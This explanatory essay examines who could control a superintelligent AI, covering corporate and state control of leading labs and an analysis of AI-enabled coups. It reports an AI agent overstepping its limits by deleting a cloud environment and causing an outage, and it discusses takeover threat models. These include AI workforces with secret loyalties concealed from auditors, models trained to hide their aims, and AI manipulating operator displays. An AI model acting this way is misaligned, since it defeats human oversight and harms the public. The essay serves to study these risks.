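# Who would control a superintelligent AI, and whether building it into existing infrastructure changes control

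## What would it mean to control a superintelligent AI?

Controlling a superintelligent AI would mean being able to direct, change or stop an AI system far more capable than people. Today's AI systems consist of a trained model, the chips that run it, and the software and machines through which it acts. Particular companies, governments and users hold each of these parts. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether anyone could still direct a system whose abilities far exceeded those of its makers. Some also expect that an AI spread through networks, devices and public infrastructure would have no single controller. Some of the disagreement arises because people on all sides use "superintelligence" and "control" loosely.

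### Superintelligence

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. AISafety.info's *What is "superintelligence"?* quotes the definition, which covers any mind that far outperforms people at thinking "in virtually all domains of interest". Chess programs play far better than any person, but they aren't superintelligent because they only play chess. The definition doesn't require a machine, since a person with a sufficiently enhanced brain would qualify. It also doesn't imply unlimited power. For example, a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful player at noughts and crosses.

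The strongest AI systems of December 2026 are much broader than a chess program but fall short of superintelligence. They outperform leading human specialists in parts of mathematics and programming, but still do much ordinary professional work worse than a competent person. This gap may not last. The UK's AI Security Institute told the prime minister in a letter that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that how far this goes is "highly uncertain" (reproduced in part in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

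The questions about control concern superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which differs from how American government documents now use the term. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order kept the existing legal definition. The new term therefore covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, which probably includes spam filters.

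### Control as setting and reaching goals

Writers who discuss "loss of control" at length seldom define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) notes this and defines control as "the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, and reliably achieve those goals". This rules out faster-than-light travel, which is not plausibly attainable, and winning the lottery without cheating, which nobody can do reliably. The paper also excludes outcomes that would happen anyway, so wanting the sun to rise does not count as controlling the sunrise.

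Chin and colleagues call whoever sets a goal an *entity*, and whatever the entity uses to reach it a *system*. A delivery company is an entity, and its trucks, drivers, schedules and bonuses make up its system. Each driver is also an entity, with their own goals, working inside the company's system. In ordinary speech, control always means control over a thing. Chin and colleagues start instead from what somebody wants to bring about, because controlling a thing isn't always enough to reach a goal, as when a farmer has a good harvest but goes hungry because they can't cook.

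An entity needs four things to be in control, including the ability to set goals and to change them. For example, when a road closes, a delivery company has to pick another route or cancel the trip. AI can make changing goals harder in ordinary ways. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system built for one purpose may be unable to afford to redirect it.

Control also requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A thermostat, for example, measures the room's temperature, compares it with the target, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The loop can fail at any step, and deciding requires a model of the surroundings that is good enough to predict what an action will do.

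Control also requires capacity. Chin and colleagues borrow the "law of requisite variety" from W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of regulation in machines and living things). Under this law, a system must have enough possible responses to match the disturbances it meets. A boiler too weak for a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Only capacity that the system will actually use counts, so if somebody has capped the boiler to save fuel, its unused power doesn't help in the blizzard.

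Finally, the goals of the parts must agree well enough with the goals of the whole. They needn't be identical. A driver who wants to learn the guitar does the company no harm, but one who steals the load does. Parts can also conflict with each other, as when one manager dismisses staff to cut costs while another hires to raise output.

There is a tradeoff between capacity and agreement. Giving a part more freedom to deal with surprises also gives it more ways to pursue a different goal, while tighter rules limit the surprises it can handle. Chin and colleagues make this point about employees and legal systems, but it seems to apply especially strongly to superintelligence, because the reason to use it is that it can do things its users can't.

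On this account, control always belongs to someone and applies at a particular level. In the example of the stolen load, the driver is fully in control of the truck and the company isn't, so whether the truck is under control depends on whose control is meant. The level matters too. If one truck skids off the road, the company still controls delivery because it can send another, but it loses that control if an earthquake stops most of its trucks. Similarly, the *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but it sank because the iceberg opened five.

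Chin and colleagues also express this as a function. Let *f*(*g*, *s*) be "yes" when system *s* can reliably achieve goal *g*, and "no" otherwise. A holder controls goal *g* if it has some system *s* available for which the answer is yes. The same holder can control one goal but not another, even when one is a sub-goal of the other. For example, a shepherd with a dog can move the flock without being able to steer each sheep. Nobody has absolute control in this framework, because no loop is perfect and no system has a response to everything. The lack of absolute control over an AI is therefore not alarming by itself.

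Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, reject the language of control and hold that outsiders can only "perturb" a social system. The reply is that they recommend watching how a system runs and shaping its conditions, which is already most of what control means here. That seems right, and it makes the dispute largely about wording.

A more serious difficulty is that an entity counts as in control if it sets only goals it can reach. On a strict reading, humanity would still count as in control if it had limited its goals to whatever a superintelligence permitted. Chin and colleagues can partly answer this, because they count losing the ability to set goals in some domain as a partial loss of control. But they leave the meanings of "plausible" and "reliable" to context, so someone still has to judge which goals people should have been able to set.

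### Three questions in one

Public statements about controlling AI tend to conflate three questions: whether people control the AI, which people control it, and what those people control through it.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the British Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham's core principle was that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". This doesn't specify which humans, so a dictator with an obedient AI would satisfy it. Burnham plainly wanted more than that, because he also called for elected governments to shape AI's future. He wanted AI to do "what we want" and to stay out of the hands of "bad actors", but didn't say who "we" are. Giella reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control with a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. That claim is about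 whether people could control the AI at all. Currently, Meta and other companies operate AI systems, rather than humanity as a body.

These definitions of control can give different answers about the same case. A company might direct its AI perfectly and use it to dominate everyone else. Or people might be unable to direct an AI and still reliably get food, shelter and working courts. Chin and colleagues allow for this, since they ask whether people can achieve what they care about and do not require them to command the machine. A court can also lose control of its own work if litigants swamp it with AI-generated fake evidence, even though no AI has gained control of anything and every user could close the program at will.

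The AI itself may also be a candidate for who is in control. Chin and colleagues treat a simple AI as a system that somebody controls, but they are willing to treat an AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps using tools or accounts, as an entity that sets goals. They don't assume that the agent is conscious, only that its behaviour is goal-directed enough. Their example is the AI agent Kiro. In December 2025, it deleted and rewrote the environment of an Amazon Web Services tool, which nobody at Amazon had as a goal, and caused an outage of more than 13 hours.

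### Six points of control

Whoever directs an AI system has to do it through something. A *point of control* is anything whose holder can decide what the system does or whether it runs. Six of them cover most cases:

- The model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it. If the maker publishes them, the result is an open-weight model, which the maker can no longer withdraw.
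- Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that training and running the model require.
- Training and instructions. Training shapes how the model tends to behave, and instructions tell it what to do in a particular job.
- Access: the accounts, keys and permissions that settle who may use the model, and for what.
- The equipment the system acts through, such as switches, vehicles, factory machines or payment systems.
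- The power to update the system or stop it.

Having one of these powers rarely gives a party the others. A thief who steals the weights but has no data centre can't run the model. The power to stop an AI overlaps with several others, since cutting the electricity also stops the model, but it is listed separately because the party with the legal right to stop a system is often not the one physically able to do it. Stopping an AI is also narrower than control in Chin and colleagues' sense, because it achieves the goal "the AI no longer runs" but may defeat every goal the AI was serving.

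### Ubiquitous computing and embedding

Mark Weiser's *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991) describes a future of *ubiquitous computing*, in which computers are built into everyday objects, joined in one network, and so common that people stop noticing them. Weiser's group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto aimed to put hundreds in every room, from inch-sized tabs to wall displays. Weiser's model was the electric motor. Around 1900, a typical factory had one engine that drove all its machines through shafts and pulleys. By 1991, a typical car contained 22 motors, and its driver had no reason to think about any of them.

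Weiser saw that filling rooms with networked computers would change what it takes to update or stop them. Nobody could shut down all the machines in a room to install new software, and it might be impossible even to find them all. Weiser also warned that networked sensors in every room could make past totalitarianism "seem like sheerest anarchy". So the same network could be hard to switch off and very useful to whoever could read it. *Intelligence is not Artificial* (Scaruffi, 2018) raises both worries about the network that has developed since, calling it "already out of control" and warning that connected machines "indirectly become spies".

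*Embedding* an AI system means building it into devices, services or infrastructure that people already depend on. This overlaps with Weiser's idea of ubiquitous computing but is not the same, since his tabs needed no advance in AI. An embedded AI also need not run inside the device. Thermostats in many homes can send their readings to a model whose weights and compute are all in one data centre a thousand kilometres away.

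### An example: balancing a power grid

Electric utilities already use AI to forecast demand and decide which repairs to make first, according to *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026). *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department is paying for tools to support grid operators in real time. The following case is invented and goes well beyond both of these uses.

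Suppose a regional grid operator uses a superintelligent AI to balance its grid. Supply has to match demand from second to second, or the grid's frequency drifts and protective equipment disconnects parts of the system. The AI reads the meters, tells power stations to raise or lower their output, charges batteries and, in a shortage, cuts customers off. The company that made the model keeps the weights private and runs the model on another company's cloud servers. A regulator can issue binding orders to everyone involved.

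| Party | What it holds | What it can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | Weights, training, updates, access to the model | Retrain the model, replace it or withdraw it | Operate the grid's switches, or run the model without a host |
| Cloud host | Compute | Slow the model or halt it | Change the model's aims, or balance the grid afterwards |
| Grid operator | Switches and meters, day-to-day instructions | Set targets, or disconnect the AI from the grid | Retrain the model, or keep it running if the maker withdraws it |
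| Regulator | Legal authority over use, updates and shutdown | Set rules, demand records, order a shutdown | Carry out its own orders, or react within seconds |

Now suppose that during a heatwave the AI keeps cutting power to the same small town. Perhaps this is the only way to save the rest of the region, or perhaps its training gave small towns too little weight. The operator can instruct it to spread the cuts more evenly. If that fails, the operator can disconnect it, but staff who haven't balanced the grid by hand for years may then black out the whole region. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the operator could still act but would no longer have the capacity. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists a New York audit of utilities' AI use that already cited risk in "growing dependency".

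The maker could correct the training, though probably not that evening, and the correction might change how the model behaves for other customers. The cloud host could halt everything at once, but it is the party least able to tell whether it should. The regulator could order a fairer rule for sharing cuts if somebody could establish what had happened. That may be difficult, since an expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to reconstruct what an AI system had done, what information it had used and why.

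Who controls this AI depends on the goal. The maker, the host and the operator can each take the AI off the grid tonight, acting alone, but possibly none of them can keep the power on without it. Treating the town fairly for the next ten years would take at least the maker, the operator and the regulator acting together. All of this assumes that the AI doesn't work against them, for instance by shaping what appears on the operator's screens. Some argue that no such arrangement would work against a superintelligence.

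The table would also change if the maker had published the model's weights. The operator could then run a copy on its own servers, if it had enough of them. The maker could no longer withdraw the model, and the cloud host would no longer be involved. The operator would have nearly all the control except the regulator's legal authority, even though the AI would be embedded in the same switches and meters.

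## Who controls the most capable AI systems today?

Several parties share control of real AI systems, much as in the hypothetical power grid. Five American companies make most of the leading models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. Each trains its own models and keeps the weights of its strongest ones private. Customers give the models day-to-day instructions, within limits the maker sets, and usually own the equipment the models act through.

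Where a model runs affects who can grant or cut off access to it. Makers decide who gets an account, but they also sell through cloud companies. Anthropic's Claude models are available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to a funding announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund. A maker can cut off a customer who reaches its models over the internet, but it may have no such power over a copy on a government's closed network. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access Claude once it is running in a national security system.

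Governments have legal authority over all these companies, but the US federal government's main agreement with them, the White House Accord of September 2026, is voluntary.

### Chips, cloud computing and business use

The makers of AI systems depend on others most for compute. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, whoever designs them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that chips designed by Nvidia provided more than 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. Synergy Research Group put Amazon's share of the cloud computing market at 29% in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%. Google is unusual in designing its own chips, running its own data centres and training its own models. The American government also has some control over compute, because it uses export licences to decide which countries may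 buy the best chips.

Anthropic rents much of its compute from competitors. The announcement on GIC's site lists deals with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of capacity, with Google and the chip company Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for use of its Colossus data centres. Google and SpaceX sell models that compete with Claude. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due within twelve months.

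These contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, including rights over what happens if Anthropic misses its rent. Broadcom supplies equipment, offers to lend Anthropic money to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026. Zinner cautions that having such rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Suppliers would also have reasons not to use them. Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4%, so if they cut it off, they would lose a large customer and much of the value of their shares in it.

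People who live near data centres also have some say over compute. Americans voted on 41 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. By the next day, with most results in, the industry had won only one, according to *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). Local opposition can move or delay a data centre, but it gives residents no say in what a model does.

Business use is concentrated too. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated in late 2025 that three companies had 88% of enterprise use through programming interfaces, which let a firm's own software call a model. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The estimate leaves out consumer products such as ChatGPT. The shares have changed a lot, and Menlo had put OpenAI's at 50% two years earlier. Businesses can evidently change supplier, which limits what any one of the three can demand of them, but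 most of those that switch move to another of the three.

### Who controls the companies

The five companies differ in who could replace their leaders. The percentages for OpenAI date from its restructuring in October 2025, and later fundraising has changed them.

| Company | Main owners | Who holds the votes | Who chooses the board | Who can remove the chief executive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
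| OpenAI | Microsoft (about 27%), the non-profit OpenAI Foundation (about 26%), staff and other investors | Shareholders, but the Foundation has special rights over the board | The Foundation | The board, which the Foundation can replace |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, founders, staff and public shareholders | Seven co-founders, who jointly have 50.1% | A trust chooses four of seven directors, and the founders in effect choose three | The board |
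| Google (through its parent, Alphabet) | Mostly public shareholders | Larry Page and Sergey Brin have just over half between them | In effect, Page and Brin | The board, which Page and Brin can replace |
| Meta | Mostly public shareholders | Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% | In effect, Zuckerberg | In effect, only Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX | Musk and other shareholders; publicly traded since June 2026 | Musk has a majority | In effect, Musk | In effect, only Musk |

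Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX all use shares with extra votes, which let founders keep control after selling most of the company. Zuckerberg and Musk are also the chief executives of their companies, and either could replace a board that tried to dismiss him. Page and Brin don't run Google day to day. They could replace its chief executive, but only if they agreed, since neither has a majority of the votes alone.

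OpenAI began as a non-profit, which is now the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation's power over the company comes from a special right to appoint and remove its directors, so it would keep that power even if its stake shrank. It is doubtful that the Foundation is a very independent check, because almost the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring.

OpenAI's history also shows that a board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive but lack the power to make the dismissal last. In November 2023 the non-profit's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days, while most of the directors who had voted to remove him left. In Chin and colleagues' terms, the board could set the goal, but the people it needed to carry on the company's work didn't share it.

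### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, raising about $81 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must therefore weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

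Anthropic has five classes of share, two of which consist of a single share each. The seven co-founders jointly own one of these single shares, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters but no claim on profits. Issuing more stock doesn't dilute that vote. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, owns only about 2% of the company. Public shareholders divide the remaining 49.9% of the vote, and Anthropic warns them in its filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold shares without votes.

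Public shareholders could still have influence if the founders disagreed. If a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The special share disappears once the arrangement has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so an outsider who won the votes would need several elections to replace the whole board.

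The other single share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five people whom Anthropic describes as having no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors, although one of those four seats needs additional approval. In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a security analyst; Ben Bernanke, a former central banker; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth trustee position was vacant. Trustees choose new trustees themselves. Each term lasts one year, and trustees can serve any number of terms.

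On paper, the trust could therefore replace Anthropic's chief executive by electing directors willing to do it. But the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Executives and staff, not the trustees, approve Claude's rules and decide which requests it refuses, under the board's supervision.

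The founders and employees together can also overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely and considers the trust better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. A vacancy can also weaken the trust's control. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) noted that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left three directors whom the trust had elected and three whom it hadn't, and the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie.

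The agreement that governs the trust isn't public. A translated *Wall Street Journal* article, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), says the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. Outsiders can see who elects the directors, but they can't fully check what would happen in a serious conflict between the trustees and the founders.

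### Chinese developers

The leading Chinese developers are mostly private or publicly traded companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba is a large online retailer and cloud provider. The state has power over them even without owning them. Companies must register AI services with the authorities and pass a security assessment before offering them to the Chinese public, and the 2017 intelligence law requires organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. No Chinese company could openly insist that the army accept terms like those Anthropic tried to set for the Pentagon.

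But many of these developers publish their weights, so the government has more power over the companies than over the copies of their models that run on foreign servers.

### Models that only their makers use

The leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell. Sometimes a few outsiders get access before general release, as when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. Until outsiders have access, the maker alone decides what the model does, and only the companies that supply its compute could interfere.

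This makes the most capable systems the hardest for outsiders to supervise. Independent tests of released models show what AI companies could do some time ago. A government that wants to know what companies can do now largely has to ask them. Usage policies don't help, because they bind a company's customers and not the company itself.

A company can also use an unreleased model to develop its successor. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that this is the core of its business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI. If that plan succeeds, a model could do its most important work before anyone outside the company has used it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Evaluators can tell others what they find if their terms allow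 it, but that doesn't give them the power to stop the work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought openly over who could set limits on Anthropic's model, Claude. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By July 2025 Anthropic was cleared for top-secret work and had a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department used a separate version of Claude whose looser rules allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. Two prohibitions remained, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

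In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill autonomously, and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts include the term "any lawful use".

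Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage or compromise government systems. Alternatively, the department might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the government to use and the second that the government needed it.

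Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Anthropic posed a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff up to 180 days to remove its products. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account of these later steps. War with Iran had begun on 28 February, and the Maven targeting system that the military used in it reportedly still ran Claude.

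Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Lin wrote that a department worried about its chain of command "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. The department's entire justification was in a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three measures. Lin also noted that officials had kept negotiating after the ban and had told Anthropic "we are very close here".

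In the second case, however, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Two of the three judges held on 25 September that the department had "ample support" for treating the continued use of Claude as a national security risk. The panel delayed the effect of its ruling, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

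One designation is therefore void, and the other has survived its first challenge. By 20 November, the full court had not yet agreed to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that day that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Anthropic had less power over the department than the argument about its "veto" suggested. Its two prohibitions existed only in a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude. The military's version recorded risk scores for what users typed, but this monitoring couldn't block anything. Anthropic had no access to the scores, so it might never have found out if an officer had used Claude for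 mass surveillance.

Anthropic did control the training. The government eventually conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings can't readily be inspected. That concession helped Anthropic in San Francisco, but it is awkward for every government that buys AI. Any supplier could in principle train a model to behave in ways the buyer wouldn't detect, so a state that doesn't train its own models has to trust its supplier.

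The state had considerable but limited power over the supplier. It could cancel contracts and threaten the company's other business, but it would have struggled to replace Claude quickly, and a court stopped its broadest measures. Being shut out of military work didn't ruin Anthropic either. Investors paid $81 billion for its shares less than nine months after the President's order.

Competition weakened Anthropic's position. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. One supplier's refusal can't prevent something if a rival will do the work. Superintelligence could change this if one company's system were far better than the rest. The government would then find it much harder to switch suppliers and would have a much stronger reason to use the Defense Production Act.

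### The objection that superintelligence is a distraction

James O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, argued in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025 that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from the power AI companies already have. A handful of people decide which models exist, what they refuse to do and who may use them. Much of the wealth from AI also goes to a small group. At the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, its roughly 5,300 founders and employees held stock worth about as much as everything the poorest third of American households owned, according to figures that Herbst quotes.

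Anthropic's filing gives this objection some support. The company justifies the founders' 50.1% partly by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", a phrase that KSL quotes. A claim about humanity's future thus helps justify giving seven people control of a company today. Readers who doubt that superintelligence is coming could reasonably see this as a familiar case of founders keeping voting control, justified in unusually grand terms.

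The claim about attention is weaker. In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risks from AI didn't make people less worried about its immediate harms. This doesn't settle whether legislators, who have limited time, neglect one problem for the other. But people who study extreme risks don't generally ignore corporate power. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter that covers human extinction, Grey and Segerie (2025) also list the concentration of power as a risk and note that it can happen without any AI system misbehaving.

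The two concerns also depend on most of the same facts. Anyone who wants to limit the companies' present power needs to know who holds the weights, the compute and the votes. Anyone worried about a future superintelligence needs to know this too, because the current holders are the most likely to still hold them when such a system arrives.

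## Could a small group use a superintelligent AI to take power?

The people who run AI companies and governments have a lot of power over AI, but they depend on many other people to get anything done. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, April 2025) that advanced AI could remove that dependence, allowing a very small group, or even one person, to seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

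### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to carry the guns, officials to run the ministries, and everyone else to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, go on strike or talk to a journalist. In October 1973, for example, the American attorney general resigned rather than obey President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and the deputy attorney general refused too. A third official carried out the order, but the refusals had made the dismissal a scandal, and Nixon was out of office within a year. Davidson and colleagues cite this episode and note that soldiers often refuse to help with coups.

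If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader no longer needs their consent. Plotters would only need enough obedient AI systems in the right places. After a coup, strikes would achieve little because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could even replace the allies who helped.

Davidson and colleagues also estimate how large an AI workforce could be. By 2030, the largest AI company might have enough chips for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI needed as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between one million and ten billion AI workers. That range is too wide to plan with, but because AI workers would work nearly five times as many hours as people do, even one million of them would do the work of about five million people, a quarter of everyone who works in research and development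 worldwide.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), a post announcing the report, compares this danger with the more familiar fear that an AI will seize power for itself. The two scenarios are nearly the same, except that in a coup the AI seizes power for the people who control it. The post also suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in whichever country leads in AI.

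### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Davidson and colleagues call AI systems *singularly loyal* if they openly obey one person or a small group. They don't expect this by default, because people will look closely at any AI that a government puts in its army. But they describe several ways it could happen. In one, a country facing a hostile rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The manufacturer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody specifies which takes priority. The robots would then obey some illegal orders.

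Telling the robots to put the law first wouldn't fully solve this. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. An AI may also know much less about the situation than a human officer would, so a plotter could deceive it with false news.

Human soldiers face the same difficulties, but they decide individually, so a coup can fail because some units refuse. Thousands of copies of one model would probably all decide the same way. An AI army could therefore be a much better or much worse safeguard against a coup than a human one, depending on how its makers trained it.

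### Secret loyalties

An AI system has a *secret loyalty* if it appears to serve its owner or the public while working for somebody else. This differs from a simple backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when it sees a particular input. A secretly loyal AI would look for ways to help the person or group it secretly serves in situations nobody had planned for.

Davidson and colleagues think the head of an AI company is the person most likely to create an AI with a hidden loyalty. The head would first replace the company's human researchers with AI systems that obey only the head, then tell those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. That model would help build its successor and pass the loyalty on, and eventually an army or a ministry would buy a later model that had inherited it. The loyalty would be hardest to hide in the first generation, because other models or the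 remaining staff might detect it. After that, the systems doing the research would help hide it.

When the report came out, researchers had already trained models to conceal their aims until they had a chance to act on them, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also took a lot of technical work, so nobody could easily have built a secret loyalty into a leading model unnoticed.

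Automating AI development could remove the people who might otherwise witness an attempt to take power. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic on the extent of this automation. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. So people still supervise most of the work closely, but that may not last long.

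Detection could improve too. Auditors can test a model on huge numbers of inputs, study its internal workings, and search its training data for signs of tampering. Their success would depend largely on having AI about as good as the company's and getting enough access from the company. For now, as the Anthropic case suggested, a buyer acting alone can't rule out a secret loyalty.

### Exclusive access

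A few people might also be able to take power because they have far better AI than everyone else, even if the army and government use none. If everyone had equally good AI, plotters would face opponents with the same capabilities. A gap could arise if fewer companies can afford the best models, or if a government merges the leading projects into one for security.

Access could also narrow within a company. Many employees can use the strongest models today because their work requires it. If AI takes over that work, the company could restrict access to a handful of executives, who could demand versions without safeguards. They might use the AI to design weapons without human staff who could raise the alarm, or to hack into a military's existing drones. They wouldn't need most of the army, since past coups, as Davidson and colleagues point out, have succeeded with a few battalions when other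 forces stayed out of the way.

The report includes a story in which all three mechanisms work together. In 2030 the US government puts a fictional Dr. Nathan Reeves in charge of a single national AI project. Reeves replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he has them make every future system secretly loyal to him. No outside organisation has AI good enough to detect the hidden loyalty, and the military buys the systems. When the president moves towards war, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House. He doesn't start out wanting to rule. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotters would also begin by seeking much less power.

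### How faster AI research could weaken checks on power

The leading AI companies are within a few months of each other, so none of them has a large advantage. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a vast one. If a company is three months ahead when AI makes its research ten times faster, it will have made two and a half years' worth of progress at the old pace by the time its rivals reach the same point. Davidson estimates a 40% chance of progress about this fast, with better software alone providing three years' worth in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, from ChatGPT.

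Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, reviewed the evidence for such an acceleration. Better AI software acts like a larger research workforce, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. A quantity called *r* compares these two effects. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

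Compute and training time may well be obstacles too, since researchers need compute to test their ideas and a single training run can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed.

If the acceleration happened, they think it could severely weaken the checks that states, companies and branches of government impose on each other. Those checks work only while nobody can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. A group with secret access to a superior AI could use it to persuade key officials.

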